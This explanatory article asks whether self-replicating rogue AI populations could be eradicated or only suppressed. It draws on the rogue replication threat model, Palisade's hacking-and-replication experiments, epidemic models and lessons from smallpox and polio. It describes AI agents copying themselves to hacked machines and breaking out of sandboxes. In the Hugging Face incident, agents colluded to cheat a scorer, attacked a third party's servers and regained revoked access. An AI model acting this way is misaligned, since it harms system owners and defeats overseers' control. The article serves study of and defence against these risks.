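# Eradicating rogue AI or suppressing it to a tolerable level

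## What a rogue AI population is, and what eradication and suppression mean

A rogue AI is an AI agent that runs and acts without the permission or control of any person or organization. If such agents could copy themselves between computers, the copies running at any given time, together with their descendants, would form a rogue population. Defenders could aim for eradication, which means permanently reducing the number of copies to zero everywhere so that the effort can end. Or they could settle for suppression, which means keeping the number low through continuing effort without aiming for zero. As of December 2026, nobody has reported a rogue population that sustains itself. Arguments about how to deal with one therefore rely on laboratory experiments, mathematical models, and past attempts to get rid of other things that spread or regroup, such as smallpox, computer worms, and terrorist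 groups.

### Weights, agents and copies

A current AI model is a file containing a huge set of numbers, called weights. Its developer produces the file by training, a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output. The file does nothing by itself. To run the model, somebody has to load the weights into the memory of powerful chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), together with software that calculates the model's replies. An agent also needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's output as commands on a computer and feeds back the results, so that the model can work through a long task step by step. A copy of a rogue AI would be the weights, the software and the harness running together on some machine.

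Anyone who has a model's weights file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone who can afford the chips can run it, and the cost is modest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end GPUs, which rent for five to eight dollars an hour. Two smaller models in the same tests each needed a single GPU, at one to two dollars an hour. Shutting down every running copy doesn't delete the file, so anyone who still has it can start the model again.

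To last, a rogue population would need computing power. No owner provides it, so the copies must either pay for it with money they earn or steal, or break into other people's machines. They must also copy their weights onto new machines and start them there, because otherwise every machine that an owner cleans or switches off is a permanent loss. And they must hide from, or outlast, the people trying to shut them down.

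RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides the ability in much the same way, into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families. But the benchmark tests each skill separately, as Air and colleagues point out, and an agent that can do each part on request may still fail to do them all in sequence.

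### The rogue replication threat model

The question of removal in its present form goes back to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The report puts these pieces into a sequence. The scenario begins when the weights of a capable model leave their developer's control because the developer publishes them, a thief takes them or the AI copies them out. Agents running on those weights then acquire money and computing power and spend both on more copies. They set up their operations so that the authorities cannot easily switch them off. Eventually the population is big enough to do serious harm.

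METR was pessimistic about switching off rogue agents, because they could spread across hidden clusters of machines that it judged impractical to find. If that is right, defenders cannot eradicate a population once it is established and can only suppress it. METR's researchers disagreed about how large such a population would grow, which matters because a few hidden clusters that stay small are a very different problem from a population that can buy hardware faster than anyone can seize it. This reasoning was about agents that did not yet exist, but two events in 2026 provided some relevant evidence.

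### Copying itself: the Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying as one task. They placed an agent on one machine and gave it a single instruction, to break into a second machine and install a working copy of the model and its harness there. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than a thousand trials in all, and these are the results against their first target.

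| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
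| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

The 81% figure measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model. No Claude model copied itself. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, and the agents had no access to those weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The rates also exclude runs in which the model declined the task. If those runs counted as failures, the rate would drop to about 72% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Excluding them seems fair for judging what a rogue agent could do, because rewording the request got around many refusals and anyone who holds an open-weight model can train the refusals away. The rate for Anthropic's models rose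 from 6% to 81% in nine months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from machines that earlier agents had set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%. Multiplying the rates for all three targets gives an unbroken chain a chance of about one in a thousand if every copy gets one try, although a copy that fails and keeps running can try again. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human action after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the experiment.

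It is unclear how far this carries over to the open internet, because the targets were easy by design. Each ran a web application with one simple weakness planted by the researchers and no firewall or intrusion detection. Each also kept login credentials where a successful intruder would find them, which real applications seldom do. The agents knew their target's address, and the target had GPUs large enough for the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs, but they did not test this. Such machines become easier to find as capable models shrink, and by October 2026 Anthropic was studying small models on household devices.

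Where suitable targets exist, agents can copy themselves much faster than companies typically detect intruders. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 estimate from the security firm Mandiant.

Being able to replicate is also different from trying to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no model attempt it spontaneously. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. A model may also replicate because a person wants it to. If a criminal releases a self-copying agent, it is a tool as long as the criminal can call it back and becomes a rogue AI once nobody can, regardless of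 what the criminal intended.

The leading developers have loosened their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Getting out: the Hugging Face incident

The other event was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on the hard tasks used a shared internal service as a message board, found a way through it to the internet, and went looking for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models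 and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what researchers from METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' transcripts. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own model on July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

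The agents reached out over the internet, but their weights and the computing that drove them stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. As a result, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), somebody could have walked up to the hardware and "pulled the plug" if all else had failed. Although the agents acted without permission, they were not quite rogue AIs by the strict definition, since OpenAI had started them and could stop them.

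The evidence that no copy escaped is decent, but most of it comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post on the incident, pressed OpenAI to show that no copy had escaped, though it granted that an escape did not seem very likely. The METR and Redwood researchers could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from their investigation. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings. Its account of what the agents took lists credentials, private data and four code repositories, and does not mention weights.

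The clean-up was about as easy as removing an AI can be, but it still went wrong. OpenAI noticed a compromise of the shared service on July 5, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. This was a small-scale resurgence, the return of a suppressed threat to a high level. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Epidemiologists would call that storage a reservoir, a place from which a threat can return after every active case has gone.

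OpenAI reported in its technical account that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had full authority over every machine and every reason to be thorough, but it still overlooked a running model for six days. A defender looking for copies on other people's machines would lack that authority and have no inventory to check against.

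### The step nobody has seen

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) defines terms for such events. An AI breaks in when it gets unauthorized access to somebody's system, and it breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. The Hugging Face agents did both. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three incidents from that summer in which OpenAI or Anthropic models overstepped their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorization. In a full escape, an AI leaves its developer's machines and runs somewhere the developer cannot reach. As far as anyone knows, this has not happened. Sourbut describes both full escape and insider infiltration, where an AI works against an organization from within, as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

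Each of the two events of 2026 involved half of a full escape. Palisade's agents were instructed to copy weights from machine to machine, and their targets had been prepared for them. OpenAI's agents broke through defenses that nobody had weakened for them, but did not copy their weights. No one has seen an agent do both outside a laboratory. Even that would produce only one free copy, whereas a population requires many copies, replaced at least as fast as defenders find them.

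### Control, elimination, eradication, extinction

Public health experts have debated for decades what it means to get rid of a disease, and their terms apply fairly well to rogue AI. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) reports the definitions that a workshop of specialists agreed on in 1997. The right-hand column below applies them to software.

| Term | Meaning for a disease | Dowdle's example | Counterpart for rogue AI |
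|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Reduction to a locally acceptable level; measures continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Suppression: few copies or little damage, while defenders keep removing copies |
| Elimination of disease | No cases in a defined area; measures continue | Neonatal tetanus | No damage in one country or network, even if copies still run |
| Elimination of infections | No infections in a defined area; measures continue | Measles, poliomyelitis | No copies running in one country or network, with a guard against return |
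| Eradication | Permanent worldwide zero; measures can stop | Smallpox | No copies running anywhere, and no need to keep looking |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in the laboratory | None | No usable weights left in any store |

Dowdle's distinction between disease and infection is useful here. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil, and nobody expects to remove it, but vaccination and clean deliveries stop it from killing newborns. Defenders might likewise harden the systems that rogue copies attack until the copies achieve nothing, without removing the copies. Whether that would be tolerable depends on what else the copies might learn to do.

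The definition of control is weak because it doesn't specify what level is "acceptable". In a report published by the CDC, the US public health agency, a group at a later conference wanted anyone who used the term "control" to put a number on the reduction. That advice is even more important for rogue AI, where the unit itself is open to dispute. Defenders could count running copies, the computing power those copies hold, or the damage they do, and one measure can fall while another rises. The same group proposed replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication", under which a region may drop its measures once there is no more risk of importing the disease. That may suit an island, but a network connected to the internet always risks importing a copy, so "elimination", which requires permanent measures, fits better.

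The distinction between eradication and extinction is the hardest to apply to AI. Smallpox counts as eradicated although laboratories still keep the virus, because the stocks are few and guarded. The weights of a popular open-weight model may sit on thousands of private drives, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can start a copy in an afternoon. If defenders shut down the last running copy in the world but had to keep paying to watch for new ones, they would have achieved worldwide elimination by Dowdle's definitions, but not eradication, which, unlike any lesser goal, allows the work to stop.

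Suppression has no such end point. If it works, the rogue population becomes endemic, meaning it persists at a roughly steady level. That level depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast defenders remove them.

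## When a population of copies dies out and when it settles at a steady level

What happens to a rogue population depends mostly on two rates. The copying rate, b, is the average number of new running copies that one copy makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of running copies that defenders shut down per day. If b is 0.20 and d is 0.25, a copy on average makes a new one every five days but runs for four days before defenders shut it down, so it leaves 0.8 new copies. That figure, b divided by d, is the reproduction number, R.

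If R stays below 1, every lineage dies out. For example, if R is 0.8, a thousand copies leave 800 successors, those leave 640, and so on. If R is above 1, the population grows until it runs short of something it needs. Nobody has measured b or d for rogue AI, so any values are illustrative.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for agents that fund themselves: a lineage persists when its spawn rate exceeds its takedown rate. This condition may be easy to meet. Copying took under an hour in the Palisade experiment, and companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. A copy that lasted that long would only have to find one more usable machine in that time to keep R at 1.

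A copy on a rented server also stops when it cannot pay, even if defenders never find it. Qu and colleagues therefore add a break-even condition, under which expected revenue must cover the model's computation, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At the rents in the Palisade experiment, a single GPU costs $168 to $336 a week, so those earnings might just support a small model. The larger model, on two GPUs, would cost at least $840 a week.

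In April 2026 Qu and colleagues thought agents could not yet support themselves reliably, partly because agents had delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. That figure is out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model's weights are not public. Qu and colleagues' other doubts, about reliability over long stretches and about agents that modify themselves, are harder to check with a single score.

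### New arrivals keep a shrinking population going

A population with R below 1 disappears only if nothing replenishes it. New copies can also come from outside, through fresh escapes, deliberate releases or somebody restarting stored weights. If i new copies arrive per day, the population settles at an average of i/(d − b) copies, where its daily net loss equals the inflow.

With b at 0.20, d at 0.25 and two arrivals a day, the average is 2/0.05, or 40 copies. Doubling the removal rate to 0.50 lowers the average to about 7, and doubling it again to 1.00 lowers it to 2.5. No removal rate brings the average to zero while copies keep arriving. Halving the arrivals halves the average at any removal rate. Ending them lets the remaining copies die out, which would take about two months at the original removal rate of 0.25.

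Han, Molchanov and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Population Processes with Immigration*, derive this formula and also calculate how much the number of copies varies around its average. When the average is 40, the standard deviation is 14. At the higher removal rate, where the average is about 7, their distribution implies that no copy is running 0.6% of the time, or about two days a year. Someone who checked the network then would find no copies and could easily conclude that the AI had been eradicated. The formula holds if copies act independently, arrivals come at a constant average rate, and b and d don't depend on the size of the population.

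The inflow may well grow. *Evolutionary AI Control*, by the independent researcher Cadotte (2026), treats unauthorized copies as the by-product of an expanding authorized population. Ecologists call this arrangement a source and a sink, because one population supplies members to another that would otherwise decline. In each generation, the authorized population multiplies by a factor above 1, and each of its members produces, on average, a small number of unauthorized copies. Each unauthorized copy leaves fewer than one successor on average.

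In this model, every unauthorized lineage eventually dies out, but the number of unauthorized copies still grows exponentially, at the same rate as the authorized population. Developers who tracked only whether lineages die out would miss this growth. Suppose the authorized agents increase by 10% per generation, one in a thousand of them produces a stray copy, and each stray leaves 0.8 successors on average. The strays then settle at about one for every 300 authorized agents. To hold the number of strays steady, developers would have to reduce the number of new strays per agent as fast as they add agents.

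Cadotte also finds that the total burden, which counts each unauthorized copy once for every generation in which it runs, stays finite only when the total inflow over all time is finite. If the inflow falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the population declines toward zero, but the total burden grows without limit. These results describe expected numbers and assume fixed rates and no feedback from the unauthorized copies to the authorized ones.

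### A limited number of machines

When b exceeds d, the population grows until usable machines become scarce. Let K be the number of machines on which a copy could run. As the number of copies, n, rises, more copying attempts land on machines that already host a copy, and the effective copying rate drops to b(1 − n/K). The population stops growing when this rate equals d, at K(1 − d/b) copies. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) gives this level for a standard model of infections that leave no immunity. Here are the results for 100,000 machines and a copying rate of 0.25.

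| Removal rate per day | R | Steady level | Steady level if removal slips by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 60,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.24 | 1.04 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.26 | 0.96 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

Populations held at low levels are the most sensitive to a loss of effort. If effort falls by 5%, a population held at 4,000 more than doubles, while one held at 60,000 hardly changes. Because R is so close to 1, the population would take more than three months to approach its new level, which gives defenders time to respond if they are tracking its size.

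Stopping at 4,000 also looks odd on these numbers, because raising the removal rate by about 4% would bring the level to zero. There may still be good reasons to stop there, because the last few thousand copies are probably harder to find than the rest, while the formula assumes that defenders shut down the same share of copies each day however few are left.

A removal rate of exactly 0.25, the threshold, eventually brings the population to zero, but the decline is extremely slow. Of 4,000 copies, about 860 would still be running after a year, and the average time to extinction is nearly seven years by Ovaskainen and Meerson's formula. Two arrivals a day would prevent extinction and hold the population near 900. Defenders aiming for zero therefore need a removal rate above the threshold, both to finish in reasonable time and to allow for a lapse. If R is 0.8, a thousand copies die out in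 roughly four months. Doubling the removal rate, which lowers R to 0.4, shortens that to about three weeks.

Defenders can also lower b. If they secure a random fifth of the usable machines, a fifth of the copying attempts fail, which lowers an R of 1.25 to 1. Vaccination works the same way. But this calculation assumes that every copy can reach every machine equally well, and the table also assumes that a machine can host a new copy as soon as somebody cleans it.

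### Luck in small populations

R is an average, so a small population can die out by luck even when R is above 1. With R at 1.25, a lineage that starts from one copy dies out 80% of the time (1/R), because defenders may catch the copy before it has made another. The chance that the lineages of ten unrelated copies all die out is only 11%. With two arrivals a day, one would found a lasting lineage within a few days on average.

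Once a population has settled at its steady level, the average time until it dies out by chance grows exponentially with that level, according to Ovaskainen and Meerson's formula. With b at 0.25 and d at 0.20, a population that hovers around 40 copies lasts about five years on average, while one that hovers around 100 lasts more than 3,000. Waiting for a population to die out by chance is therefore an option only at a few dozen copies, and only without inflow.

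This applies when chance events affect each copy independently. A security patch or a cloud provider's purge of suspicious accounts hits many copies at once, and in the models that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, strong shared fluctuations of this kind put even large populations at real risk of extinction. When the fluctuations are also brief, most extinctions come from short, very severe episodes. That is some reason to prefer a coordinated sweep to the same effort spread over a year. However, these models describe random changes in an animal's environment, and a capable agent might see a sweep coming.

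### Uneven networks

The analysis so far assumes that all machines are equally well connected. Real networks have hubs, which can remove the threshold at R = 1 that the case for eradication depends on.

The idea came from a puzzle about computer viruses. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, analyzed 814 viruses recorded between February 1996 and March 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but the rest had characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months for two types of virus and about 7 months for a third, even though antivirus software against a new strain usually came out within days or weeks. The surviving viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the even-mixing model, infections can stay that low for so long only if R is barely above 1, as in the 4,000-copy row of the table, and it was hard to believe that this was true of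 every surviving virus.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed this to the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most machines have few connections and a few have an enormous number. These hubs catch the infection repeatedly and pass it to many other machines before anyone cleans them. They defined the spreading rate as the rate of infection along a connection divided by the rate of cure. In a very large scale-free network, an infection persists at any spreading rate above zero, although it may infect only a tiny share of machines. If every machine has six connections, an infection needs a spreading rate of about 0.17 to survive. In their scale-free network, which also averages six connections per machine, a rate of 0.05 keeps about 0.25% of machines infected.

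*Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees* (Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues, 2019) later proved when an infection on a random network dies out and when it persists. If highly connected machines are exponentially rare, a weak enough infection dies out fairly soon. If they are more common than that, any infection survives for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

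Real networks are finite, so they do have an approximate threshold rate of spread below which copies die out. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) gives it as the average number of connections per machine divided by the average of the square of that number. For an uneven network of 10,000 machines, this can be about a tenth of the threshold in an even network with the same number of connections. Defenders who estimated the required removal rate from the average number of connections alone could then set it ten times too low.

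Defenders can exploit the same unevenness by protecting the best-connected machines first. In simulations for *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that this eradicated the infection in a scale-free network once about 16% of machines were protected. When they protected machines at random instead, the infection survived even at very high coverage. In an even network, random protection eradicated it at about 38% coverage.

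It isn't clear which picture fits rogue AI. The viruses of the 1990s traveled along people's contacts, by e-mail and floppy disk. An agent that scans the internet or rents servers can try any address, which is closer to even mixing. One that spreads through stolen credentials would depend on hubs, such as cloud providers and shared code repositories, where one login opens many machines. In that case, a small number of companies could do much of the removal. But if those companies left gaps, copies could survive even when the average removal rate looked high enough to eliminate them.

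### Teams of agents and the population threshold

AI agents can divide up work and share what they find, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, whereas copies of a virus don't benefit from each other's presence. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) works out how this cooperation affects population growth.

In their model, time runs in rounds, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost in each. Agents working alone each try to add new ones, succeeding with probability q and adding κ agents on average per success. The population grows, whatever its size, if q is above μ/κ, which is the same threshold as R = 1. Agents working together make one joint attempt per round, and its probability of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents, N. A success lets every member add κ agents. Growth per round is then N(κp(N) − μ), which can be negative for a small group and positive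 for a large one, even if the agents are identical.

The model for p(N), the chance that N agents succeed, treats hacking as a search through branching possibilities, in which more agents explore more branches. The chance of failure shrinks as N to the power −β, where β measures how much teamwork helps. In the worked case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to break even, and β is 0.035, so doubling the team cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. A population of 16 therefore shrinks, and it would need more than about 463 agents to grow. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

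The threshold makes suppression easier at first, because once defenders push a population below it, ordinary removal can eliminate the rest, provided no copies come in from outside. But it also makes suppression more dangerous, because nothing brings a population back down once it has crossed the threshold. A population at the steady level in the table returns to that level after a disturbance, whereas a single burst of new releases can push a population just under the takeoff threshold over it.

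The threshold also falls when defenders slacken. If losses per round fall by 10% in the worked case, the threshold drops from 463 to about 230, so a group of 300 that had been shrinking starts to grow. Raising losses by a quarter lifts the threshold to about 2,900. Anyone who proposed to tolerate a few hundred copies would need to know the threshold and estimate it again whenever the copies got better at hacking, since greater skill lowers it. Cutting off communication between copies might help as much as shutting many of them down, because copies that cannot pool their work count as several small groups.

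How seriously to take this depends mostly on β, and there is little evidence about its value. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-bench Pro, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. The fitted values range from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test does not measure whether a team can add members. Crawley and Tanaka call the fits a consistency check and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold.

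The threshold in the example depends on the form of teamwork. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, it rises to about 1,714 agents. If a shared bottleneck caps what a team can achieve, the threshold is about 550, but with weaker teamwork every population shrinks, so there is no threshold. If crowding makes very large teams worse, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

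All versions assume a constant mix of agents, unlimited machines, and a loss rate that doesn't depend on size. The last assumption probably overstates the danger, since a large coordinated group should be easier to notice. The assumption that one joint success lets every member add agents matters even more. It is reasonable if the team has found a flaw that opens thousands of machines, but if it has broken into a single data center with room for fifty copies, the gain per agent shrinks as the team grows, and the runaway growth disappears.

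Cadotte describes a similar threshold for two lineages that help each other, for instance with one supplying credentials and the other computing power. Either lineage alone shrinks by a quarter per generation. Together they grow if both start out numerous enough and shrink if both start out rare. Testing each kind of agent separately would therefore not reveal that they can grow together.

### Alternating between controls that each work

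Defenders will change their methods over time, and Cadotte shows that this can backfire even when each method works on its own. For example, some copies might run on rented servers and others on hijacked machines. Under one set of controls, copies on rented servers leave no successors, but each copy on a hijacked machine places two on rented servers before it is removed. Under the other set, the roles are reversed. Either set, kept in place, wipes out the population within two generations, but alternating them each generation can make the population double each time.

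If defenders switch methods every generation, 100 copies on hijacked machines become 200 on rented servers. After the next switch, those become 400 on hijacked machines, and the population keeps doubling. Keeping either method in place for one more generation would wipe out the copies, but defenders switch to the other one first.

The example is extreme because each kind of copy produces only the other kind. Cadotte therefore gives a milder version in which both kinds always leave some successors of each kind. Either set of controls alone then cuts the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, but alternating them still doubles it. Keeping each set in place for at least two generations makes the population shrink again.

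He also gives a general test for a mixed strategy. Defenders assign a fixed weight to each kind of copy. If every method they might use reduces the weighted total by at least some fixed percentage per generation, the population declines regardless of the order in which they use the methods. The test assumes that defenders know how many copies of each kind a copy of any given kind produces under each method, and that these numbers stay constant. The numbers would change if copies adapted to the controls, and selection among copies could change them even if no single copy adapted.

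Switching between methods against a rogue population can happen without anyone planning it. If cloud providers crack down one month and owners of hijacked machines the next, each group may correctly report that its own measures work while the total number of copies keeps rising. A generation could be as short as a few days, so keeping one method in place for two generations is not a long commitment, but somebody has to coordinate it across organizations that have no authority over one another.

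## What makes a threat eradicable: smallpox, polio and invasive species

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The campaign against polio began in 1988 with many of the same advantages and is still running 38 years later. Much of the difference comes from how easily health workers can find an infection and how much time they have to act on it, and both would matter for rogue AI. Campaigns against invasive plants and insects suggest that the size of the population when someone first notices it also matters.

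### Why smallpox could be eradicated

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it, smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed 1.5 to 2 million. The last natural case occurred less than eleven years later, in October 1977. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's own history of the campaign, puts the total cost at about $300 million and lists the features of the disease that helped:

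- The virus infected only humans, so it could not return from animals.
- Nobody carried it for long. Patients died or recovered, and survivors were immune, essentially for life.
- Patients had a distinctive rash, and infected people without symptoms did not pass the virus on.
- The vaccine was cheap and easy to give, withstood heat, and protected people for a long time.
- The disease was severe enough to worry health authorities everywhere.

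According to the chapter, no other human infection has this combination. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* points out that the vaccine also left a sore on the skin, so even untrained staff could check that it had worked.

Edward Jenner promoted vaccination in the 1790s, but it failed to eradicate smallpox for more than 150 years. *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) reports that health services in West and Central Africa and in India gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet epidemics kept returning. Much of the vaccine was bad, and in 1967 at most a tenth of the supply in affected countries met WHO's standards.

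A better strategy, which became known as ring vaccination, emerged during the civil war in eastern Nigeria in 1967 and 1968. Bill Foege, a missionary under contract to the CDC, did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so he vaccinated only the families and close contacts of patients. The outbreaks there ended, as Breman (2021) recounts in *Smallpox Eradication*.

In its developed form, searchers went from village to village looking for the rash. When they found a patient, the program isolated him at home, supplied his food, and hired a guard to keep him there until the scabs fell off. Teams then vaccinated everyone he had met since falling ill, and then everyone living within five kilometers, whom they had listed house by house. Officials also sent word to the place where he had probably caught the disease and to every place he had visited since, so that teams there could do the same.

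Ring vaccination needs far less vaccine than protecting a whole population because it immunizes only the people the virus is likely to reach next. If vaccinators choose people at random, they must immunize a share of 1 − 1/R to stop the spread, where R is the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. Winter and Moss (2024) explain this formula in *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*. Breman's estimate that R is 3 to 6 for smallpox gives a share between 67% and 83%, which is in line with the campaign's original target of 80%.

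Ring vaccination works only if someone finds the patients. In Bangladesh, health services had been reporting fewer than 5% of cases before the campaign. India at one point had 150,000 people searching, and the program paid rewards for reports of confirmed cases. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues modeled outbreaks in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (2004) and found that rings can contain them if doctors diagnose cases rapidly, although even a successful effort may take a long time. Searchers had some time, because a newly infected person took one to two weeks to fall ill and did not infect others before that.

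Even with these advantages, eradication could have failed. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought smallpox back after the war of independence, and the country did not stop it again until 1975. Civil war and refugee movements spread it from Ethiopia into Somalia just as the campaign was about to finish. *Lessons and Benefits* judges that several national programs succeeded only narrowly, often because of lucky political developments.

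### Why polio is still here

In 1988 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The program has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus. Type 2 was eradicated first, in 1999, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. Type 1 is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. These are the worldwide figures from WHO (2026). The right-hand column shows the number of wild viruses that laboratories found in sewage, healthy children and other sources.

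| Year | Cases of wild polio | Wild virus found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 224 |
| 2019 | 176 | 468 |
| 2020 | 140 | 504 |
| 2021 | 6 | 66 |
| 2022 | 30 | 63 |
| 2023 | 12 | 189 |
| 2024 | 99 | 772 |
| 2025 | 52 | 760 |

WHO aimed to stop wild poliovirus in 2026, but cases have risen. Afghanistan had 42 by October 23, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Rahmati's *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026* (2026) puts the two countries' combined total at 60 by early December.

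Most people with polio have no symptoms, which is the biggest difference from smallpox. About one infection in 200 leads to paralysis, according to WHO figures cited by Newsday, so 60 cases suggest roughly 12,000 infections. By the time a child is paralyzed, the virus has usually passed through many others without being noticed. Vaccinating a ring of people around that child would miss most of the people spreading it, so the program must vaccinate nearly all young children repeatedly. Pakistan's last campaign of 2026 aims to reach more than 45 million.

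The table shows that visible cases can be misleading. In 2023 wild polio paralyzed only 12 people, but laboratories found the virus elsewhere three times as often as the year before, and in 2024 cases rose to 99. In 2025 cases fell by almost half while detections elsewhere barely changed, and in 2026 cases rose again. More testing may explain some of the increase in detections. Still, a defender who counted only the rogue copies that did obvious damage could be misled in the same way.

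Vaccinators also cannot reach every child. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) gives the example of Bannu, a northwestern district where security restrictions have kept children from getting the vaccine. A third of Pakistan's cases in 2026 came from there. Afghan authorities blame the rise in their country's cases on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. A few inaccessible places can therefore keep a global program from finishing for years, even if it succeeds everywhere else.

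### When the vaccine causes outbreaks

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children shed this virus, which may immunize the people around them. But where few people are immune, it can keep passing from child to child and mutate until it causes paralysis again. Akst's *Polio Vaccination Causes More Infections than Wild Virus* reports that by November 2019 there had been 157 such cases that year, and that vaccine-derived viruses were paralyzing more children than wild ones.

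In 2016, the program tried to remove part of this risk by having countries withdraw the type 2 strain from the vaccine and continue with types 1 and 3. Wild type 2 had disappeared long before, so the strain no longer prevented wild cases but could still start outbreaks. However, some vaccine-derived type 2 viruses were still circulating, and children born after the switch had little of the immunity that prevents spread. To stop the resulting outbreaks, health workers had to use live type 2 vaccine again, which could start new outbreaks where coverage was low.

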